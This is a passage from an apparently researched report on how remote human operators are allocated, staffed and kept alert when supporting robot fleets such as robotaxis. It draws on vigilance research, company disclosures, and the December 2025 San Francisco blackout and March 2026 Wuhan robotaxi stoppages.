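If the exact duration of each job is known, allocating operators becomes a scheduling problem. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, consider robots that can do every task alone but work faster with an operator. They prove that finding the schedule that finishes all the work soonest is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their practical method starts with a simple schedule and repeatedly removes the tasks that hold up the rest. This approach suits a warehouse with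 a fixed list of orders better than a taxi service, where future requests are unknown.

A waiting robot may also solve its own problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies software agents that put questions to a shared human and can keep looking for the answer after they ask. If only the human can answer, every answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work to do, the best order is to start with the most important question. If agents can find answers themselves, that order may no longer be best. Waymo's cars also often settle a question before a human agent replies. A car waiting for a delivery van to pull away may need no help a minute later, so it can make sense to help a car behind a fallen tree first, even if both delays are equally harmful.

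All these rules need current information about every robot, including those that have not asked for help. Continuously streaming video from a thousand cars would use a lot of network capacity. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses compact messages from the vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need an operator and to explain the situation to the operator quickly.

### When the helper has to travel

The rules so far assume that an operator can reach any robot from the same desk. Field crews have to travel to each robot and start the next trip from there, so each choice changes how long the next rescue will take.

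Suppose a crew is at its depot when four taxis break down. One is 5 minutes to the east, and the others are 8, 9 and 10 minutes to the west along the same road. If the crew goes to the nearest taxi first, the taxis wait 5, 18, 19 and 20 minutes, ignoring repair time, for a total of 62 minutes. If it goes west first, they wait 8, 9, 10 and 25 minutes, a total of 52. The second route cuts the total wait by 10 minutes, but the passenger in the eastern taxi waits 25 minutes instead of 5.

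*Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studies this problem for small robots that drive between rows of crops and get stuck on weeds or fallen plants. The software represents the supervisor, the robots and the control centre as points on a map. The reward for visiting a robot is the extra distance it is expected to cover afterwards, and the penalty for each leg of the route is the supervisor's travel time. The software finds the route with the greatest total reward minus penalties, which may leave out some robots. It sends the supervisor towards the first robot on the route and recalculates at the next timestep, because other robots may have moved or failed. It also favours robots that are far behind, since the job ends only when the last robot finishes.

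In simulations with four, six and nine robots, this method finished the work faster than all four simpler rules, but it beat the best of them by only about 2 to 5 percent. With six unreliable robots, the planned route took 906 timesteps, going to the nearest stuck robot took 929, and going to the robot with the highest immediate reward took 1,190. A farm could use the nearest-robot rule with little delay, but a poorly chosen simple rule would slow the work much more.

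Robots spent more time waiting for help under the planned route than under the nearest-robot rule. That is acceptable on a farm, where the aim is to finish the field. But a taxi fleet has no common finishing time, and a stuck taxi may have a passenger inside or be blocking a fire engine. Ji and colleagues' method would therefore need a different goal before a robotaxi company could use it.

### Throughput or safety

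The usefulness of an allocation rule depends on the goal it is designed to meet. Return on human effort rewards throughput, the amount of work the fleet completes. Hoque and colleagues note that in a dangerous setting the goal could instead be to minimise constraint violations, but they do not test a rule designed for that.

Their hand task shows how much the two goals can differ. After training, the researchers ran each policy for another 10,000 timesteps, with no human help except hard resets after the hand dropped the cube.

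| Allocation rule during training | Tasks completed | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| No remote control, only recorded demonstrations | 70 | 523 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | 4,296 | 1,398 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| C.U.R. | 6,033 | 2,344 |
| Random | 7,360 | 2,954 |

The random rule produced the policy that completed the most tasks, but that policy also dropped the cube most often. The policy with the fewest drops hardly completed any tasks. Neither measure is a sensible guide alone, because a robot can avoid accidents without completing any tasks. The two goals do not always conflict, since C.U.R. led to both the most completed tasks and the fewest falls on the two-legged walking task.

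The same conflict arises when an operator has to choose between two robots. Suppose car A has pulled over with a passenger and needs 15 seconds of help to continue. Car B is empty, has stopped just past a bend on a fast road, and needs two minutes. Helping A first is better for throughput, because a minute of operator time could restart four trips like A's but only half of one like B's. But if each minute of waiting carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious injury for A and a 1 in 10,000 chance for B, helping B first is much safer.

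Helping A first would delay B by only 15 seconds. The main danger is a steady stream of easy requests, because a throughput rule would put them all ahead of B. With one operator, twenty of them would leave B on the bend for an extra five minutes, adding a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious injury.

A company could combine the two goals by putting a price on injuries and ranking cars by the cost of delay per minute of operator time. If a minute's delay costs $1 in lost fares for A and 50 cents for B, B comes first when the price of a serious injury is above about $76,000, and any realistic price is far higher. The probabilities are harder to estimate, because serious injuries are so rare that a company may have almost no data on how they depend on waiting time.

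Fixed priority categories need less data. A control room could give top priority to every car that is in a live traffic lane or near an emergency vehicle, and use throughput to rank the cars within each category. The top category has to stay small, because if half the fleet qualifies, operators still have to decide which dangerous case to handle first.

C.U.R. also uses fixed categories, but its order favours throughput. If one delivery robot has fallen harmlessly onto a grass verge and another is about to roll into a busy road, C.U.R. sends the only operator to the fallen one. Swapping the categories would fix this case, but would leave fallen robots idle whenever the risk detector raises a false alarm. If separate staff handled resets and remote control, as in *HELP*, both robots could get help at once.

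Any measure of effort should also count people outside the company, such as the first responders who had to step in during many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines. Under the ROHE formula, a police officer who moves a stuck taxi improves the company's score, because the car returns to work without using operator time.

Averages can hide harm to the people who most need a quick response. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates a hospital where delivery robots sometimes need help from staff. With two robots, the share of deliveries that were late was 0.37 percentage points higher than with human porters alone, but among urgent deliveries it was 0.82 points higher. The delays came mainly from the robots' need for human support and the resulting queues, even though the average wait for support was less than two minutes.

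## How well people watch many robots for hours

Operators detect fewer rare events the longer they watch. They may also stop checking software that is usually right, and they need time to work out what is happening when they join a scene late. Research on allocation rules usually leaves out these limits and treats every operator as equally alert at any hour and able to understand a scene at once. The three problems need different remedies. A rest break, for instance, can restore an operator's attention, but it won't help them understand an unfamiliar junction faster.

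### Missing rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best length for a shift. He built the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer move in steps like a clock hand and had to report the occasional double step.

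The fall in detection that Mackworth found, which was clear after the first half hour, is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories where people watched a fixed spot for signals that appeared about 30 times an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In another, they fell from about 67 percent to just above 50 percent after 120 minutes, and in the third, from about 72 percent to just above 50 percent after 80 minutes.

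People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or because they have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real problems the person reports, F is the share of harmless events they report, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an operator starts a shift by reporting 80 percent of real problems and 5 percent of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later, the operator reports only 65 percent of real problems. If false reports have fallen to 1.8 percent, d′ is still 2.5, and the operator has only become more cautious. If false reports are still at 5 percent, d′ has dropped to 2.0, and the operator has become worse at recognising problems. Clearer instructions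 about when to report a problem might help in the first case, but the second calls for rest or a better display.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether people detect less over time because they lose sensitivity or because they become more cautious about reporting. *The vigilance decrement* recounts a 1995 analysis of 138 test conditions from 42 studies, which found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Critics replied in 2016 that people in many modern tests make almost no false reports, so extra caution can't reduce them and looks like lost sensitivity. A 2021 experiment that used a different method found both changes, along with lapses in which people did not respond at all. Planning for all three seems safest.

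People may also become more cautious about reporting signals as they learn how rare the signals are. One analysis of 30 published studies suggested that people overestimate the rate at first, then report fewer signals as they discover the true rate. This is a problem for robot fleets because each improvement in the robots makes failures rarer and gives operators less reason to expect one.

Signals that stay in view are much easier to catch than brief ones. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection of these lasting signals does not decline over time. A robotaxi that has stopped in a junction remains on the screen until someone deals with it, so even a tired operator will probably notice it. If a car swerves towards a cyclist for a second, the operator has only that second to see it.

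### Long shifts with several drones

Operators of several drones can have very little to do. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues gave people four-hour sessions in which the simulated vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes (*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, 2013). The participants were distracted for almost half the time.

The person with the highest score paid the most attention, according to MIT News. But the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, because he looked back at the screen often enough to help the software when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Glancing back was probably enough because people could deal with most events in the simulation at their next glance, so these results are weak evidence about tasks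 where a problem lasts only a second.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, another MIT team, tested whether an alarm could produce this pattern of regular glances. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, doorbell-like chimes prompted them at varying rates to look at the screen. The chimes had no significant effect on attention or scores, and some students found them confusing because they were already looking. The most distracted student did seem to follow the chimes. He scored above the group's average with them and below it without them, but his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first.

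The required tasks took up only 2.1 percent of each session, or about five minutes. The students worked for 14.6 percent of the time, or about 35 minutes, largely because they gave the vehicles unnecessary instructions, such as a new search area. An experiment at Coventry University found something similar with cars. Its 24 participants watched three to nine simulated vehicles and referred any that seemed to need help to a separate operator. Some people intervened too often when they had only three vehicles to watch. A bored operator may therefore interrupt robots that are working properly, as well as miss some that need help.

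### How closely the experiments resemble control rooms

Laboratory tests of vigilance are much simpler than work in a control room. Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation* that a participant typically watches one display for one kind of signal, while an operator of several drones has to switch between tasks with help from software. The tests can also be unrealistic. Researchers need enough false reports to calculate d′, so some design tasks that provoke them, although people on a real watch may make hardly any.

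The drone simulations are closer to the real job, but they have other weaknesses. Mkrtchyan and colleagues recruited students aged 18 to 24, let them use laptops and phones, and offered a $250 gift card to the best performer. Those students were distracted 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. The gap between two groups doing similar work is so large that neither figure is a reliable estimate for professional operators. No simulated session lasted as long as a working shift or involved a risk of injury.

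Evidence from real work supports the experimental findings, though it reveals little about the size of the effect. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite research in which bored air traffic controllers reacted more slowly than others, and mention the airliner whose crew flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009. The experiments are good evidence that long, quiet watching causes trouble, but a robotaxi company can't use them to predict how many failures its operators will miss.

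### Trusting software that is usually right

People pay less attention to a machine as they get used to it working well. In their second session, the MIT students gave the vehicles their full attention 58 percent of the time, less than in the first. Several said they now knew the system and felt satisfied watching it less.

Operators can fail to look where they should even when they ride inside the vehicle. Ahlström's *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* reports that operators aboard self-driving shuttles were generally alert enough, but missed 21 percent of appropriate glances to the left, 38 percent to the right, and 58 percent behind the vehicle. The project studied only eight operators and did not show that trust caused the missed glances, but Ahlström sees a particular need for ways to keep operators aware as they grow more confident in the vehicle.

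Operators who answer requests show over-trust by approving plans out of habit. Suppose a car's proposed plan is right 99 times in 100 and an operator handles 200 requests in a shift. A careful operator spends 15 seconds on each plan and catches nine out of ten of the bad ones, so 99.9 percent of their answers are right. A careless operator who approves every plan in three seconds is still right 99 percent of the time and works five times as fast.

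Ordinary performance measures may therefore make the wrong operator look better. According to the companies' letters to Senator Markey, Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, and Motional measures successful completion and the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Both companies also supervise their operators, and speed matters to a passenger in a blocked lane. But a reviewer who checks a random 20 of the careless operator's 200 answers has an 81 percent chance of seeing neither of the two bad plans. Reviewers would learn more by checking a larger share of the requests where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as the question about the school bus in Austin.

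### Joining a scene late

An operator who takes a robot's request for help has to build situation awareness from scratch. Researchers often measure this awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised ground robots that sometimes asked for help. The simulation paused five times, and each time participants answered questions about what they had noticed, what it meant and what they expected next. They answered separately for each robot, which matters because someone can follow one robot closely and know almost nothing about another.

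Mutzenich (2022), whose doctoral thesis examines how long remote operators need to build this awareness, expects them always to have less of it than a person in the vehicle. One reason is that a remote operator may not have seen what happened before joining. If a police officer waved a robotaxi to a stop and then turned away, a person in the car would know why it was waiting, but a remote operator who joined 20 seconds later would see only an officer standing in the road. Waymo's agents can rewind the video to find out, but the car has to wait while they do.

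Switching between different kinds of robot makes monitoring harder. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people watched for hazards in simulated ground and air traffic. On the ground, eight other vehicles surrounded their own, and the cameras faced forwards, to both sides at the front, and backwards. In the air, 14 other drones flew at three heights, and the cameras faced forwards, backwards, up and down. An operator who has spent an hour with delivery robots might forget to check above and below a drone.

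Helping operators understand a scene slightly faster can reduce their workload considerably. In the fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each make one 60-second request an hour, a better display that cut ten seconds from every request would keep 20 operators busy 69 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. Without that display, the company would need four more operators on duty to reduce the workload as much.

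Operators might also understand scenes faster if they specialised. Chen, Korver and Phillips (2025), in *NAVI*, propose testing this by giving each operator one area, such as a neighbourhood, or one type of problem, such as bad weather. However, splitting a pool of twenty operators into two teams of ten would raise the average wait from about 6 seconds to about 18. If local knowledge cut each request from 60 seconds to 55, the wait would be only about 8 seconds, because shorter requests free operators sooner. The average time from request to answer would then be 63 seconds, compared with 66 for the single pool. Quite a small gain in speed could therefore make up for splitting the pool, provided that requests divide evenly between the teams.

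### What changes when robots ask for help

A help request removes much of the need to watch. It stays in the queue until somebody answers it, so the operator doesn't have to catch a brief signal on one of many screens. Waymo and Tesla work this way. Zoox's letter is less clear, because it says that the TeleGuidance team monitors the fleet but also that its tacticians are not involved until a car requests help.

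Switching between cars may be harder when operators work in a shared pool. An operator who watches the same five cars all morning has some idea of where each one is and what it has been doing, whereas one in a pool may get a different car on a different street every time. Operators may also still approve requests out of habit, particularly when the car sends its own plan and they only have to accept it.

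Operators' idle time depends largely on the size of the fleet. In the earlier example, 24 operators serve 1,000 vehicles and each is busy 69 percent of the time, so there is little chance to get bored. If a small company runs 20 trucks with the same request rate per vehicle and keeps two people on duty in case one is occupied, each of them handles requests for ten minutes an hour. The MIT drone experiments are therefore a better guide to small fleets and quiet nights than to a busy robotaxi service.

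### Shifts, breaks and training

Markey asked the seven companies how long their operators work and how they deal with fatigue and distraction. Some companies answered in much more detail than others.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk | Coursework, shadowing and supervised practice |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including all breaks | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Course lasting several days, simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles |
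| Motional | No figure | No figure | About 60 days |
| Nuro | No figure | No figure | Structured programme, no length given |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Classroom and driving practice, then simulated cases |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including night shifts | Agents can log out when tired | Separate certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |
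| Zoox | No figure | Regular breaks, no length given | Further training when tools or service areas change |

The experiments support regular breaks. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 study in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of reactions. If breaks are evenly spaced, May's operators work for about an hour at a time and Tesla's for nearly two. May's schedule is closer to what the evidence supports, but 75 minutes would still be a long time to watch a screen continuously, since detection in Mackworth's test had fallen after half an hour. That length is more reasonable for people who answer requests and have short pauses between them.

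Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the hardest to justify from these studies. They are three times as long as the MIT sessions, and some run overnight. Interiano writes that operators alternate between three and four working days a week, which gives them more days to recover, and that they can report fatigue without retaliation. Long shifts also mean fewer handovers. But extra days off do not help an operator who is tired near the end of a shift and still has to answer a truck's request.

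Night work is a particular concern because people often sleep badly around it. A standard reaction test, in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer starts, can detect the effects of sleep loss in as little as three minutes. May asks its operators before each shift whether they are well rested, and managers assess them too. Operators who need the pay may judge themselves too favourably, so a three-minute test would add a measurement to their own opinion. Waymo can avoid some night work because 9 p.m. in Arizona is noon in the Philippines, though Waymo does not say in its letter which centres cover which hours. The US-based Event Response Team cannot benefit from this time difference.

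Aurora limits the use of personal devices, May keeps phones out of sight and out of reach, and Waymo bans them from the operations floor. These rules make sense for anyone who has to catch a brief event. They are harder to justify for an operator waiting for requests that come with an audible alert, because several of the best performers in the MIT experiments were distracted for long periods. Waymo also bans devices for security reasons, which the attention experiments did not test.

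Training probably improves judgement more than stamina. The 2025 review mentions an early report that people who practised from one day to the next detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms. Motional's 60 days of classroom teaching, closed-course practice and supervised work could produce a similar improvement. But the wartime radar operators were also well trained, and they still detected fewer signals as a watch went on.

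Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, while urging them to pay more attention had no effect. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo's team leaders hold monthly coaching sessions. Both can teach an operator to avoid a mistake, but feedback has to arrive during a shift to counter a decline in that shift. Zoox says its supervisors monitor tacticians in real time and give immediate feedback, which is closer to what Mackworth tested.

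### Remedies for lost attention

Planted test events are a promising way to discourage operators from approving requests out of habit. Airport security staff see images of fake weapons added to X-rays of real bags. A robotaxi company could put recorded requests with known answers into an operator's queue. Waymo plays back real events in training, so it already has suitable material.

Suppose an operator handles 200 real requests in a shift, two of them with bad plans, and the company adds ten recorded requests with bad plans as tests. The share of bad plans rises from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent, so the operator has more reason to check each one. The company can also quickly tell whether the operator is checking, because someone who approves everything fails all ten tests, while someone who catches 90 percent of bad plans fails about one on average. At 15 seconds each, the tests take two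 and a half minutes of the shift.

A 1969 experiment supports this indirectly. Participants looked at rows of six discs and had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. When such rows were more common, participants detected more of them but also made more false reports. Planted events might therefore make operators reject some good plans and delay the cars involved. The software would also have to remove planted events whenever real requests were waiting, and prevent answers to recorded requests from reaching real cars.

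There is good evidence that rotation helps operators who watch continuously, because interruptions restore their attention. Moving someone who monitors drones to another job every half hour or so would be worthwhile, but the replacement needs time to learn what each drone is doing. Having both people watch together briefly would reduce this problem. Operators who answer separate requests can rotate more easily because they can leave between requests.

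A workload floor, a minimum amount of work for each operator, is harder to get right. The simplest way to create one is to put fewer people on duty, but then there may be too few when many robots need help at once. Inventing work to keep people busy could lead to needless interventions, like those in the Coventry experiment. A better option is to have idle operators review the random samples of unflagged trips that help reveal silent failures.

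For the fleet of 1,000 cars making 20 trips each a day, reviewing 1 percent of trips means 200 recordings, or 50 hours of work a day at 15 minutes each. Twenty-four operators on duty around the clock have about 176 idle hours a day between them, enough for the reviews. But spreading the reviews evenly would raise their workload from 69 to 78 percent, above the level at which several studies found that performance suffers. Operators should therefore do the reviews in quiet hours and be able to drop them as soon as a request arrives.

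A second opinion makes sense for a small number of dangerous approvals, such as passing a school bus or entering a fire scene. If 2 percent of requests needed two operators, the workload would rise by only about 2 percent. But two people may make the same mistake about the same unclear video, as in the school-bus example. If each operator misses one bad plan in ten, and half of those misses come from such shared mistakes, both will miss about one in nineteen. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred.

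The second operator should therefore answer without seeing the first operator's decision, and should have another camera view if one is available. When the two disagree or both find the picture unclear, the car should stay where it is if that is safe.

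## When many robots need help at the same time

The staffing calculations so far assume that robots ask for help independently of one another. In the example fleet of 1,000 cars, one car meets a fallen branch while another across town gets stuck behind a badly parked van, and the control room receives about 17 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the fleet will almost never send 80 in one minute. A power cut could cause 80 requests a minute for hours, because every car in the district would meet traffic lights that had stopped working.

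Correlated failures are failures that happen together because they share a cause. The cause may be in the cars' surroundings, such as a flood or a crowd leaving a stadium, or in something the cars all depend on, such as a mobile network or the company's servers. The mass stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025 began with the cars' surroundings. The one in Wuhan in March 2026 may have begun with the company's systems, although nobody has confirmed this.

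### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the outage became significant at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from an agent before it goes, and it waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours of the outage. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried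 to park its cars or return them to their depots. It reopened the next day, except where the power was still off.

The city's records show trouble earlier in the afternoon. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the police, fire and emergency departments, reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in. Both accounts could be true, since a single stuck car can obstruct firefighters without noticeably increasing requests.

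By early evening, the delays were affecting other emergencies. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:28 city staff asked Waymo to move the car, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a crew would arrive. At 5:43 a dispatcher called about another Waymo that was blocking a fire crew's route, and the dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders that day. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, and one lasted 53 minutes.

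Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA, both mistakenly report the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it got.

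In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on, presumably after an agent answered in many cases. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city's records show that first responders moved at least four, and the city thinks the true number is higher because its staff were too busy with urgent work to report every case.

SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers does not free a car that is already stuck, and the other cars may still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out on their way to a depot.

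The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, held a hearing about the blackout on March 2, 2026, but did not learn how long the cars had waited for answers. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

The published figures don't fully explain the backlog either. *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings happened in the hour before the suspension, and each needed a 30-second confirmation, agents would have received 58 requests a minute, enough to occupy 29 of them. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty two months later. Agents were also serving other cities, and only some may have had the right certification, but it still seems likely that requests took much longer than usual or that cars sent far more of them than the number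 of crossings suggests.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen weak systems across the industry for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when there are too many to answer, and says these could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith was speculating about Waymo, but Koopman reached a similar view, calling the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

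### How a backlog builds

A control room can fall behind quickly. In the example fleet, 20 operators each take one minute to answer a request. Suppose a blackout raises each moving car's requests from one to five an hour, and each car waits in place for an answer. The fleet now sends 83 requests a minute and the operators answer 20, so the queue grows by more than 60 cars a minute.

The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a stopped car sends no new requests. If N is the number of cars, S the number stopped, r the requests per hour from each moving car, c the number of operators and m the requests each operator can answer in an hour, then

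dS/dt = r(N − S) − cm.

Starting with no cars stopped, the solution is

S(t) = (N − cm/r) × (1 − e^(−rt)).

After ten minutes, about 430 cars have stopped, and the number eventually settles at 760. The 240 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. On average, each car drives for 12 minutes and then stands still for 38.

A much smaller rise in requests also causes serious trouble.

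| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars stopped in the long run | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 18 | Just over 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 760 | 38 minutes |

The 20 operators are busy 83 percent of the time on an ordinary day, so they can handle about 20 percent more requests. If requests rise by 50 percent, a fifth of the fleet eventually ends up stopped in the road.

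The backlog also lasts longer than the power outage that caused it. If the power comes back when 760 cars are waiting, and each moving car goes back to one request an hour, the operators need almost an hour and a half to clear the queue. They have little spare time because the cars they free start sending ordinary requests again.

A real surge could be milder, since some cars will find a way forward before anyone answers. It could also be worse, because stopped cars block others. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from the blackout. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, describes lines of cars that all get stuck when the first one does not know what to do. The article also reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's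 fireworks on July 4, 2026. Waymo had by then changed its software to deal with dark traffic signals, but that could hardly help with a crowd.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis stopped on roads across Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). In a statement early the next morning, the police gave system failure as the preliminary cause and said that all the passengers were safe, that nobody was hurt and that the investigation was continuing.

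The widely reported figure of at least 100 stalled cars came from a traffic officer in a news video, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police statement did not include it. Carscoops (2026) puts the number at about 200. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so most of the fleet may have been unaffected. Some of those cars were probably parked or charging, but nobody has said publicly why the failure affected some cars and not others.

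*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His journey took nearly two hours instead of 20 minutes. He called customer service repeatedly but got no answer, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after someone responded through its emergency call system.

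One of the other passengers reached customer service through the emergency button in little more than ten seconds and then got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another found that the system cut off every emergency call, and had to ring the ordinary customer service line more than 20 times before anyone answered, as 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. The police recorded no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

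Sources give different explanations for the stoppage. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. Carscoops repeats an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. The July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) states as fact that the cars stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud, but it cites no official finding.

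Lu's car moved once someone responded, which suggests that it could still drive and was waiting for outside input. Either a lost connection or a mistaken command could explain that, and this was only one car. In April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. Five months later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. The company resumed service in a few outlying districts in August. The stoppage had also led China to halt new robotaxi permits for a time, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

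The right remedy depends on the cause. More operators could have shortened the queue in San Francisco. If the Wuhan cars lost their connection, no number of operators could have reached them. If engineers sent a mistaken command, the company needs stricter limits on who can instruct many cars at once.

### Why stopping is riskier for a whole fleet

A single stopped car usually causes only a delay, because other drivers can go around it and an operator or a crew can free it. Stopping is more dangerous on an elevated ring road at night, where a stationary car can be hit from behind. It is riskier everywhere when hundreds of cars stop at once, because getting around them and freeing them depends on most streets being clear and most staff being available.

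If a fire engine's route crosses 20 of a district's 1,000 junctions, a car that blocks a junction at random has a 2 percent chance of being on the route. With 50 blocked junctions, the chance that at least one is on the route rises to 64 percent, and with 430 it is practically certain. The driver can avoid a single stopped car by taking another street, but when many junctions are blocked, the other streets have stopped cars too.

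Retrieval also becomes much slower. If a crew needs half an hour for each car, including travel, ten crews can clear 62 cars in about three hours. They would need more than 21 hours to clear 430, even if the stopped cars never blocked the crews.

An event that leaves many robots needing help at once may also cause other emergencies. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40 percent more calls than usual, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent, partly because people get trapped in lifts when the power fails. Most of the 911 calls were unrelated to driverless cars, but the cars were blocking streets on a day when more ambulances and fire engines than usual needed to get through.

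A car's software decides whether to stop based on the car's own surroundings. The four-hundredth car to stop therefore does so on the same basis as the first, unless the company gives the software information about the rest of the fleet. Smith adds that handling each car separately makes it hard to free cars in the right order when they block one another.

### Staffing for requests that arrive in batches

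Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how many operators a control room needs when requests arrive in groups. In the system they envision, a group usually comes from a single car. When the car expects trouble, it simulates many possible versions of the next few moments, and several people respond at once. They note that bursts of requests and tightly packed lines of cars can also produce groups.

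They set a limit on how often the control room can run out of capacity. Let Q be the number of requests already there, B the size of the next batch and C the number of operators. A company chooses an acceptable probability ε and then finds the smallest C that meets one of two conditions:

- P(Q ≥ C) ≤ ε, so that at least part of a new batch nearly always gets an immediate answer.
- P(Q + B > C) ≤ ε, so that the whole batch nearly always does.

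The two conditions are almost the same when requests arrive one at a time, but the second requires many more people when they arrive in large batches. Suppose the example fleet still sends 1,000 requests an hour, but in 20 batches of 50. The second condition then requires at least 50 operators, although the average workload would keep only 17 of them busy.

Even if all 20 operators are free when a batch of requests arrives, the average wait is long. The first 20 cars get an answer immediately, the next 20 wait one minute and the last ten wait two, so the average is 48 seconds. The same number of independent requests would wait about 6 seconds on average.

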